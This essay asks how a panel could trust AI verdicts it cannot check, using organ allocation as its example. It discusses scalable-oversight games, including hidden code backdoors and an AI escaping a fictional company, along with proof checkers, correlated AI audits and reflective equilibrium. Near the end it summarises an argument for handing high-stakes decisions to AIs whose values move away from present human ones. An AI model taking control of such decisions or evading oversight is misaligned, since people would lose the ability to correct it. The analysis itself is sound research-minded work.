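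Failures may also have a common cause. If the only possible failure is a single flaw shared by every judge on the chain, and it has a 2% chance of being present, the whole chain is sound 98% of the time, which is much better than 67%. But when the flaw is present, the judges all agree, so nobody sees a reason to look for it. The panel might take the 20 approvals for 20 separate confirmations, although each judge had only repeated the error of the one before. A prejudice that nearly all people share is more likely than 2% to be there at the start. Grading for competence might remove it, but a judge that undervalues disabled patients may also grade arguments on their behalf as poorly reasoned.

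Treating each step as a success or a failure ignores gradual drift. Suppose each judge gives a child's youth 2% more weight than the judge before it. No judge would object to so small a change in its successor, but after 20 steps the weight would be almost 50% higher. If the changes were random, they would mostly cancel out, and the final weight would typically be within about 10% of the original. The panel could detect drift by comparing the last judge with the first. It would then have to decide whether the difference was an error or an improvement, which is the kind of question it built the chain to answer.

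### Estimates from four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how often such a chain would work. In this process, which they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next.

They measured ability in Elo points, the system that chess uses to rate players. In any contest:

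chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They had language models play four games against each other and gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. The results showed how much greater general ability helped in each role.

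The ratings show why a chain might do better than a single overseer, and why a longer chain isn't always better. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability, and skill as overseer and as opponent both rise point for point with general ability. The overseer must oversee an AI 800 points more capable than itself. In a single step, it is effectively 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the chance of winning all four is 33%. With twenty steps of 40 points, each overseer wins 89% of the time, but the chance of winning all twenty falls to 9%. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally able opponent, a single step would be best, with about a 1% chance of success.

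Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to the ratings from their games. The table gives their estimates for a target AI 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | As the judge, pick the right answer after two AIs argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
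| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour that another AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate's figure is far higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, and the estimates for debate settle at about 50% when the gap is large. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges, which is a good sign for oversight. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped opponents more than overseers because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

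These figures are estimates. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, and they acknowledge that in a real chain an error at one step might make errors at others more or less likely. They also told the opponents to deceive, so a chain of AIs that were trying to help might do much better. But the calculation assumes that every AI that loses to its overseer can be trusted to oversee the next. Catching an AI lying in a game of Mafia doesn't make it honest, so developers would still need a way to use what the overseer had learned to make a better AI. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

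The games leave out the most difficult part of the organ panel's task, which is telling when oversight has failed. Engels and colleagues could tell because each game had a definite winner.

### Whether AIs can recognize good work

The first AI judge in the chain has to recognize good work in a field where nobody can look up the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability on AI safety research. They used experienced researchers' opinions as the standard because usually nobody knows which of two proposed projects would have turned out better.

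An AI, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. The other models' results were compatible with guessing.

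Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric in their instructions told researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Developers can probably correct faults like these. More worryingly, models shown examples of the researchers' preferences often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. If the graders in a ladder learned this way, they would pass on the original graders' tastes rather than their competence.

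The human results also cast some doubt on the ladder's premise. Before discussion, and counting judgments at every level of confidence, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%. The proposals had already survived several rounds of selection, so many may have been about equally good. But in about a fifth of the cases that Baig and colleagues analysed, researchers disagreed about values, specifically how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality. The organ panel would face the same problem when comparing schedules that were each better in some respects.

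A low score on this test shows that a model disagrees with the researchers, but it doesn't prove that the model has bad judgment, because a model with better judgment than theirs would also lose marks. The test also may not have captured the best judgment of either the researchers or the model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and notes that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better with more effort, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

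AIs do much better when experiments can correct them. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed experiments, another AI ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The two tests suggest that AIs may become very good at producing research before they can reliably tell good proposals from bad ones, which is the reverse of what the ladder assumes. The comparison is loose, because the tests used different models and only Sherburn's let models learn from results.

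In debate experiments with checkable answers, Elasky and colleagues found that how much better a critic was at checking solutions than at producing them didn't predict whether it would help a weaker judge. The critic's advantage over the judge did predict this. The paper also cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models become better critics but produce work that is harder to criticize. Each step up the chain may therefore improve the grader while making its task harder, and nobody has measured which effect is greater over many steps.

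Researchers could test a short chain of AIs in which people can still assess the last one's judgments. Members of the public might choose an AI to judge organ allocations among 30 patients. That AI would choose a second, and the second would choose a third. Transplant specialists would then assess whether each AI was better than the last. If quality stopped rising after two or three steps, the specialists would see it, even if the AIs kept approving their successors. No study described here has tried this, either for organ allocation or for philosophy.

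## Support that does not depend on people judging the case

A chain of AI judges still ends with a judge assessing the schedule. People also accept some results that nobody has assessed as a whole. They can accept a proof too long to read because they endorse the program that checked it, or a forecast from a program they don't understand because of the program's past record. The organ panel might find similar support for the schedule.

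### A proof nobody can survey

In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest. Such a map must contain an arrangement of regions from a certain list. But any map that contains one of those arrangements and needs five colours can be turned into a smaller map that also needs five, so there can be no smallest one. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Appel and Haken reduced the list to 1,936 arrangements and then to 1,482, and used supercomputers to check each one.

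The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Mathematicians find a traditional proof convincing, can write it in a formal language, and can go through all of it. Nobody can go through all of the four-colour proof, so mathematicians have to trust a computer for part of it. They trust it on empirical grounds, namely that the machine works and that the program does what its programmers intended. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem as they know the result of an experiment, and can be wrong about it in the same way.

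Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, and that an argument whose steps are all right is a proof whether or not anyone can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that long calculations by hand also rest on an empirical belief, namely that the person made no slips. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's story of an early talk at which people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while those under 40 could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

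Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998. Someone in the middle of a long proof relies on remembering that they proved an earlier step. Burge thinks they are entitled to do this without first testing their memory, unless they have a reason to doubt it. *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains what he means by entitlement. A person has a justification for a belief if they can cite good reasons for it, but they can have an entitlement without being able to cite any. Burge argued that Appel and Haken were similarly entitled to rely on their program, because it carried out their own reasoning.

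This reply works because Appel and Haken understood their program. At any moment they could, in principle, have said which arrangement it was working on and what it was doing. Nobody can say this about a neural network drawing up an organ schedule, so Burge's argument does not entitle the panel to rely on the network. It could entitle them to rely on a simpler program that checks the network's work. An AI may find a proof in a way nobody understands, as long as a program people do understand then checks every step.

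### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whereas a person making random checks would examine only some of the steps. The rules are the same no matter who or what wrote the proof.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's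 staff, wrote a version in about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about six years.

The agents couldn't simply copy the published arguments, because some had gaps or mistakes. Most of these were minor, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the most substantial problem was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved a different way.

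Without such a check, written proofs can be published with errors that nobody has noticed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript invalidated both its argument and a construction that two others depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, adds that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign.

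Someone who accepts the classification because of Axiom's work has to endorse the checker, the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, but doesn't have to endorse any particular step of the proof.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. According to the Lean manual, a check is meaningful only if people believe the statement has the intended meaning and trust the authors of any imported libraries to be honest.

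Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is 3 or more. In an example from Xena, someone writes this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The claim is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake, since nobody could find a valid proof. A statement that is true but weaker than people think is more dangerous. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe a theorem with a condition that nothing can satisfy, which makes it true but empty.

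Suppose the health ministry wants proof that no child will wait more than two years for a kidney. The engineers define a child as a patient whose recorded age is below 18. If the database records ages in months, the theorem covers only children under 18 months. If it records years of birth, no patient's entry is below 18, so the theorem is true even if every child waits ten years. The kernel would accept a valid proof of either statement, and a panel that read only the English summary would wrongly believe that the theorem covered every child.

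The panel could avoid this by reading the definitions, but there may be many. The statement of Axiom's theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of them. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence because a mistaken definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. A proof would be weaker evidence that a theorem about children's waiting times was stated correctly, because the faulty versions are easier to prove than the right one.

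People can also mistake a check of one theorem for a check of another. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers can easily misread "comes with Lean code" as "is proved in Lean".

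The check also doesn't cover an explanation in ordinary language. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the chatbot to put this proof into Lean, it corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also found differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and its Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the code requires five. The Lean check shows that the theorem is correct, but people still have to check the written argument. Likewise, if the organ AI proved that its schedule had some property, its explanation of why might still be wrong.

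### Errors in the checker

The checker may also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, which let users prove a contradiction and therefore anything. A separate checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that a newer version had already fixed. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after receiving the report.

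Paulson (2026) doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that second checkers are worth the trouble, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI had helped find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each checker, so it is still much harder to get a false proof past two checkers than past one.

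Lean now comes with four additional checkers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of them, con-leche, has been proved unable to accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory contains none. The official kernel checked this proof, and con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler, so people have to trust some software that nobody has proved correct. But they can test that software on many other proofs, and experts can read the kernel. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians turned to it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner has not seen an AI try to exploit bugs in Lean without being told to.

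An AI could prove that the organ schedule gives no kidney to two patients or that every transplant matches blood types. Given a forecast of organ arrivals and a weight for each consideration, it might prove that no other schedule scores higher. If the panel endorsed a precise definition of a fair schedule, a proof could show that a schedule for 10,000 patients meets it. Agreement on 3,000 choices between two patients cannot show this. But the panel would first have to find a definition it could endorse, and the forecast would need support from outside mathematics.

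### Choosing between experts

People rely on doctors and engineers without a proof that their conclusions are right. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. whether other experts agree
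3. what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including their credentials
4. whether either expert has an interest or a bias that might distort their judgment
5. how often each has been right before

Suppose two AIs draw up rival schedules. The panel could hear them argue, but the more persuasive AI may not be more accurate. A third AI's appraisal is useful only if the panel has reason to trust that AI. Evidence about bias might include which company built each system and what its training rewarded. For instance, an AI may have been trained to win the approval of the same panel that is now evaluating it.

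Goldman thought a track record might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction, but can look at the sky on the predicted day. An organ AI also makes predictions that anyone can check later. Suppose one AI gives each of 500 transplanted kidneys a 90% chance of working a year later, while another gives each a 70% chance. If 450 are working after a year, the panel has good reason to prefer the first AI's forecasts, even without knowing how either AI makes them.

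Later events will not show whether a child's youth got the right weight against an adult's years of waiting. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore much better support for the facts that go into the schedule than for the way it balances patients' claims.

### Trusting a process by its results

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek make a related argument about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Many simulations have too many steps for anyone to follow, but Durán and Formanek think people can still be justified in believing the results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

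People can look for evidence that a simulation is reliable by checking whether the program solves its equations accurately, whether its output matches observations, and whether the result holds when they change the assumptions. They can also look at how well earlier simulations of the same kind worked. Experts can use their knowledge of the subject to build the model and interpret its results. People endorse the process based on all this evidence.

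Researchers could run one of these tests on the German kidney simulation, which passed, and the US lung simulation, which failed, because they could compare each simulation's output with a count of real transplants. An AI's moral verdicts can be compared only with people's own judgments, so the panel can test them only on cases it can assess.

Computational reliabilism also inherits what philosophers call the generality problem. Any result comes from many processes, depending on how broadly people describe them. The process "this AI choosing between two patients" has an excellent record, but it didn't produce the schedule. The broader process "this AI answering questions about organs" did produce it, but its record contains no schedules. The panel can't use the record to choose between these descriptions, because it first has to know whether choosing between two patients and drawing up a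 schedule are similar in the respects that matter.

### From checkable questions to ethics

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, proposed using track records to decide which AI to trust on questions nobody can check. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might put great weight on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories. The developers would see which AI did best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting. They would then trust its answers to the other questions because its way of reasoning had worked on those.

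Bentham's Bulldog considers selecting AIs for success in science arguably the most promising plan for getting them to do philosophy. People already seem to know things that nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the edge of the visible universe. Natural selection favoured reasoning because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people have since used it to settle some philosophical questions. An AI selected for success in science might likewise turn out to be good at ethics.

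A reader on Forethought's site disputes the example of the stars. People are confident that distant stars still exist because well-tested laws of physics explain why the stars go out of sight and give no reason to think they stop existing. The reader believes that moral progress also comes from experience of the world. But if confidence about the stars depends on a tested theory that covers both visible and invisible stars, the example doesn't help Shulman's proposal much, because nobody has a tested theory that covers both eclipses and the claims of children.

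The main objection, which Bentham's Bulldog also raises, is that ethics may require the right starting intuitions. Reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, so an AI that started with the wrong values could reason perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose five of the 100 AIs in a contest predict eclipses, drug trials and elections equally well. Four give a child's youth the same moral weight, and the fifth gives it twice as much. The contest can't show which weight is right, because none of the predictions depended on that weight.

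Bentham's Bulldog replies that the training that makes an AI superintelligent might also make its intuitions generally accurate. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't. This reply works well for some moral errors. For example, a panel member might care more about one patient in a photograph than about 300 in a table, and an AI that understood the numbers better could correct for that. But two people who picture every patient equally well can still disagree about how much a patient's youth should count.

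Bentham's Bulldog adds that if this method can't provide assurance, it is hard to see what could. Another commenter on Forethought's site objects that people can do more than extrapolate from a record of success, because they can also adjust for how ethics differs from science, or ask whether an AI's standards of reasoning are plausible in themselves. In response, Bentham's Bulldog suggests also testing the AIs on ethical cases where people are confident of the answer. That would remove an AI with monstrous values, but these are again simple cases, and the five finalists might agree on all of them.

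The proposal looks better if a correct verdict is one that people would endorse after ideal reflection, because finding it then partly involves predicting people's views. The engineers could ask each AI how the panel members' views would change after a month of discussion, hold the discussion, and compare the predictions with the results. An AI that did well on many such tests would have a record of predicting the effects of reflection, but only for a month of discussion among real people, which is far from ideal reflection.

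### Agreement between AIs

The ministry could also ask several AIs and rely on what they agree about, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests doing with the winners of Shulman's contest. Goldman warned that agreement adds little if the experts aren't independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Most groups are somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence. Suppose n judges estimate a quantity, such as the number of years a transplant will add to a patient's life. They are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from this number of independent judges:

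effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance, or average squared size, of the random errors. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, but errors with correlation ρ only partly cancel, so the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges, and a thousand count as just under two. If the correlation were 0.1, ten judges would count as about 5.3, so making the judges more different can help far more than adding new ones.

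Even this may overstate the value of agreement, because the formula describes only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge gives disabled patients two years too few, the average is also two years too low. The engineers could estimate the correlation for forecasts whose outcomes they later learn. For contested moral weights, they can see how often the judges agree, but not whether they are right.

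Lean's checkers show how shared errors arise even in careful work. One of them, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its developer had carried over that part of the design. Nanoda had a different bug, with a separate origin. Two AIs may have much more in common than two proof checkers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AIs can share internal settings, training data and the biases of whatever system rewarded them. Human reviewers also share biases, and different studies may use the same methods and assumptions.

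Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by an AI, each providing evidence that the AI's successor isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they all fail together. Audits of the schedule could have the same problem. Suppose the schedule is as likely to be good as bad, and ten AI audits each have a 90% chance of approving a good schedule and a 30% chance of approving a bad one. If the audits are independent and all ten approve, the chance that the schedule is bad is about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose all ten assume that hospitals report honestly, but there is a 10% chance that they don't, in which case every audit approves the schedule whether it is good or bad. After ten approvals, the chance that the schedule is bad is then about 19%.

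Checking the audits two at a time might not reveal the problem. According to Bowkis and colleagues, groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. Using only a few important papers makes the dependence easier to understand, but people then have to trust whoever chose the papers.

### Which hard cases can have which support

These kinds of support suit different hard cases, and the schedule contains several of them.

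| Kind of hard case | Example | Best available support | What people endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large to survey, but with a precise standard | Does any kidney go to two patients? | A computer-checked proof | The checker, the formal statement and the records |
| A forecast that people can check later | How many transplanted kidneys will still work in five years? | A track record, and agreement between AIs whose errors are largely independent | The forecasting process |
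| A result people will never observe | How many patients would have lived under a rejected schedule? | A tested theory that also covers the unobserved case | The theory and the evidence for it |
| A missing concept that serves an aim people already have | Does an unfamiliar measure identify patients who will do well? | Trials that compare outcomes | The aim and the design of the trial |
| What people would think after reflection | Would the panel still favour parents after a month of discussion? | A record of predicting real changes of mind | The conditions of reflection and the predictor |
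| A balance of values with no agreed standard | How much should youth count against waiting time? | Success in other fields and agreement between AIs, both weak | A way of reasoning and its starting intuitions |

A hard case can move to a better-supported row. The surgeon of 1850 couldn't have understood a column for blood type, but he could have counted deaths among patients whose treatment followed it and among those whose treatment didn't. The balance between youth and waiting time could move to the first row if the panel had a principle that settled it precisely, because an AI could then prove that the schedule complied. The panel would still need grounds other than that proof for endorsing the principle.

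## Deriving principles from verdicts people cannot check

Step 4 of the argument is that general principles are justified if they fit both the simple verdicts and the hard ones. In the example, officials noticed that the panel's choices and the AI's schedule both fit the rule that no length of waiting outweighs ten years of expected life (principle A). Principle B adds one exception to this rule, for situations where following it for years would leave a whole group of patients with almost no chance of a kidney. The exception never applies to a single choice between two patients, so A and B give the same verdict on every pair. They give different verdicts on parts of the schedule, and there the AI's verdicts fit A. The ministry wants to know whether this is a reason to write A into law rather than B.

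### When nobody can reconsider a verdict

In reflective equilibrium, principles and judgments can each overturn the other. Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate this with an imaginary person called Oona. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that the US economic system is unjust. She sets the last belief aside because she may hold it only out of envy. She then compares two principles of justice. The first is that society should maximize total well-being, which would require her to give up her belief about hard work. The second is that society should provide fair opportunities and have rules that benefit the worst off. She prefers the second, but it doesn't quite fit her belief about taxes. She asks why hard-working people should support surfers who choose not to work, and decides that taxes should pay for education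 and healthcare instead.

Oona could do this because she knew how confident she was in each belief, could ask why she held it, and could replace it with a narrower one. The panel can do none of this with the AI's verdict that a certain patient should wait until the eighth year. Its members can't tell whether the verdict rests on a good reason or on the AI's equivalent of envy. Suppose A fits 9,700 of the AI's hard verdicts and conflicts with 300. The panel could dismiss the 300 as errors or amend A to fit them, but examining those cases wouldn't help it choose, as it would help Oona.

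According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a principle, however elegant, can affect a person's reflective equilibrium only through judgments that person holds. The AI's verdicts aren't the panel's judgments, so the panel can use them only as evidence about what to believe.

Philosophers sometimes borrow judgments too. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, recommends taking judgments about cases from the public, because philosophers' own judgments may already reflect the principles they favour. A philosopher can't adjust other people's judgments as Oona adjusted hers, but one who doubts a borrowed judgment can still think about the case or ask people why they judged it that way.

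The panel can also assess the principles directly, since people have considered judgments about general rules as well as about cases. Its members might find B's exception convincing as soon as they hear it, which would support B without any help from the AI. But a principle can sound right until people see what it requires, and nobody can assess the cases that would show what A and B require.

### Treating verdicts as instrument readings

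Scientists routinely use data they can't reconsider. *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) describes reflective equilibrium as a familiar scientific method with a new name. Scientists build a theory to explain their observations. When an observation doesn't fit, they dismiss it as noise or change the theory, and the right choice depends partly on what they know about how the experiment works. The panel could treat the 300 awkward verdicts the same way if it knew enough about the AI.

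Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out Cummins's argument that philosophers lack this knowledge about their own intuitions. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, critics asked whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to test the telescope on something of known size and shape. To test intuitions in the same way, philosophers would need to know the right answers without relying on intuition. They could get those answers from a complete theory of the subject, but if they had one, they would no longer need the intuitions. Similarly, a panel with a complete theory of fair schedules could check the AI's verdicts, but it could also use the theory to choose between A and B.

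Irikefe replies that nothing could pass such a strict test. An eye specialist relies on their own sight to check a patient's, and a chain of such checks must begin with eyes that nobody has tested. Galileo's telescope didn't pass either. Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, points out that people tested it on objects such as towers but not on the mountains of the moon, and that opponents exploited this.

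Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, ask for less. They think people can trust an instrument on new cases if they have some cases with known answers and a theory that explains why the instrument should also work on the rest. They concluded that philosophers did not yet have a good way to calibrate intuitions but might find one. Irikefe thinks a suitable theory already exists. In this theory, people judge philosophers' imaginary cases with the same abilities they use in everyday life, and these abilities should still work on cases that could easily happen in the actual world. Similarly, an ordinary chess player can make sense of an unfamiliar move because the board and pieces haven't changed.

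The organ panel has the known cases, its 3,000 pairs, but it lacks the theory. Irikefe's explanation is about abilities that people evolved and practised together, and it gives no reason to expect a neural network to judge schedules the way it judges pairs. If researchers could identify the steps the AI takes to reach its verdicts, and found the same steps for pairs and schedules, the panel would have at least part of the theory it needs.

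### Two principles and an AI of uncertain reliability

A short calculation shows how much depends on this theory. Suppose the panel begins with no preference between A and B, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that one of them gives the right verdict in every hard case while the other gives the wrong one. Let r be the AI's reliability, the chance that its verdict on such a case is right. If the panel knows that r is 90%, a verdict that agrees with A is nine times as likely if A is right as if B is. One such verdict therefore makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of A, and a second makes them 81 to 1.

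If the panel doesn't know r, it has to average over the values r might have:

odds in favour of A after n verdicts for A = average of rⁿ ÷ average of (1 − r)ⁿ

The first average is the chance that the AI gives n verdicts for A if A is right. The second is the chance that it gives the same verdicts if B is right, which would make them all mistakes.

If every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely, both averages are 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many verdicts agree. From a long run of agreement, the panel can infer that the AI is consistent, and so that r is probably close to 1 or close to 0, but not which.

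Now suppose the probability density of r is 2r, so that a reliability of 80% is twice as likely as one of 40%. The averages are then 2 ÷ (n + 2) and 2 ÷ ((n + 1)(n + 2)), and their ratio gives odds of n + 1 to 1.

| What the panel believes about the AI's reliability on hard cases | Odds for A after one verdict | Odds for A after ten agreeing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| It is 90% | 9 to 1 | About 3.5 billion to 1 |
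| It could equally be anything from 50% to 100% | 3 to 1 | 2,047 to 1 |
| Higher values are proportionately more likely | 2 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| It could equally be anything from 0% to 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The same ten verdicts can therefore make A almost certain or leave its probability unchanged, depending on how much reason the panel has to think the AI is reliable on hard cases. Without any such reason, collecting more verdicts on hard cases is useless.

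The second row shows that the panel would gain a great deal just by establishing that the AI is right more often than it is wrong. The panel cannot safely assume this, even about a capable system. If B is the right principle and the AI always applies A, it is wrong in every case where the two differ.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the AI is equally reliable in every hard case, whichever principle is right, and that its errors are independent once r is fixed. Real cases will break some of these assumptions. For example, if the right principle is a third one that nobody has thought of, the odds could overwhelmingly favour A over B even though both are wrong.

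The panel's record of 3,000 agreements could help only indirectly, by raising its estimate of r, and that depends on steps 2 and 3. If either step fails, a principle that fits the hard verdicts well doesn't make up for it, because an AI can be consistently wrong, just as a person's beliefs can be coherent without being credible.

### When the AI learned the principle first

The AI's training may have included principle A, perhaps in a written constitution or books and articles that defend something like it. Its verdicts would then give A no support, for the same reason that Rawls excluded judgments people made by consciously applying a principle.

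Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a rule against a related kind of circularity. In a wide equilibrium, background theories should support a principle on grounds that are at least partly independent of the judgments it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that says so. They then also argue for the principle on the grounds that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choices, and that nobody's choices are free. If they deny free choice only because of their original conviction, this second argument gives the principle no additional support.

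One critic, Michael DePaul, thinks the rule is unnecessary, because a person who invented background beliefs to suit their conclusions wouldn't be following the method at all. That deals with deliberate cheating, but with an AI the same problem can arise without anyone cheating, because different people may write the training documents, collect the verdicts and derive the principle without ever meeting.

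Even a modest chance of circularity limits what the verdicts can show. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI always applies A, and an 80% chance that it judges each case with 90% reliability. One verdict for A makes the odds in favor of A about 3.3 to 1, and two make them about 4.1 to 1. The odds then fall with each further verdict for A, to 2.4 to 1 after ten and 1.2 to 1 after thirty. A judge who is right 90% of the time would probably have made a mistake by then, so an unbroken run suggests that the AI always applies A. In this example, 29 verdicts for A and one for B would be far better evidence for A than 30 for A, because an AI that always applied A could not have produced the exception.

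The engineers could investigate by training one copy of the AI with A in its constitution, another with B and a third with neither. If each of the first two favoured the principle in its own constitution, neither set of verdicts would be evidence for A or B. If all three favoured A, the constitution would not explain their agreement, but the books and articles still might. Removing every trace of a common moral idea from an AI's training text would be very difficult.

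### Letting the AI reach its own equilibrium

Unlike the panel, an AI that can assess the schedule may be able to notice that 300 of its verdicts conflict with principle A, work out why, and revise either the verdicts or the principle. This restores adjustment in both directions, but only within the AI.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a much more general case for allowing this. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that their values should change in response to moral argument rather than preserve the values of people today. One reason is that mistakes about difficult moral questions could waste almost everything of value in the future. For instance, some philosophers think the best population has the most total welfare, while others think an extra life improves the world only if that life is better than a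 certain level. A world designed by the second group might contain about 1% of the possible value if the first group is right, and the first group's ideal world might be worse than nothing if the second group is right. Philosophers who have spent their lives on this question still disagree, so Bentham's Bulldog expects reflective AIs to have a better chance of answering it.

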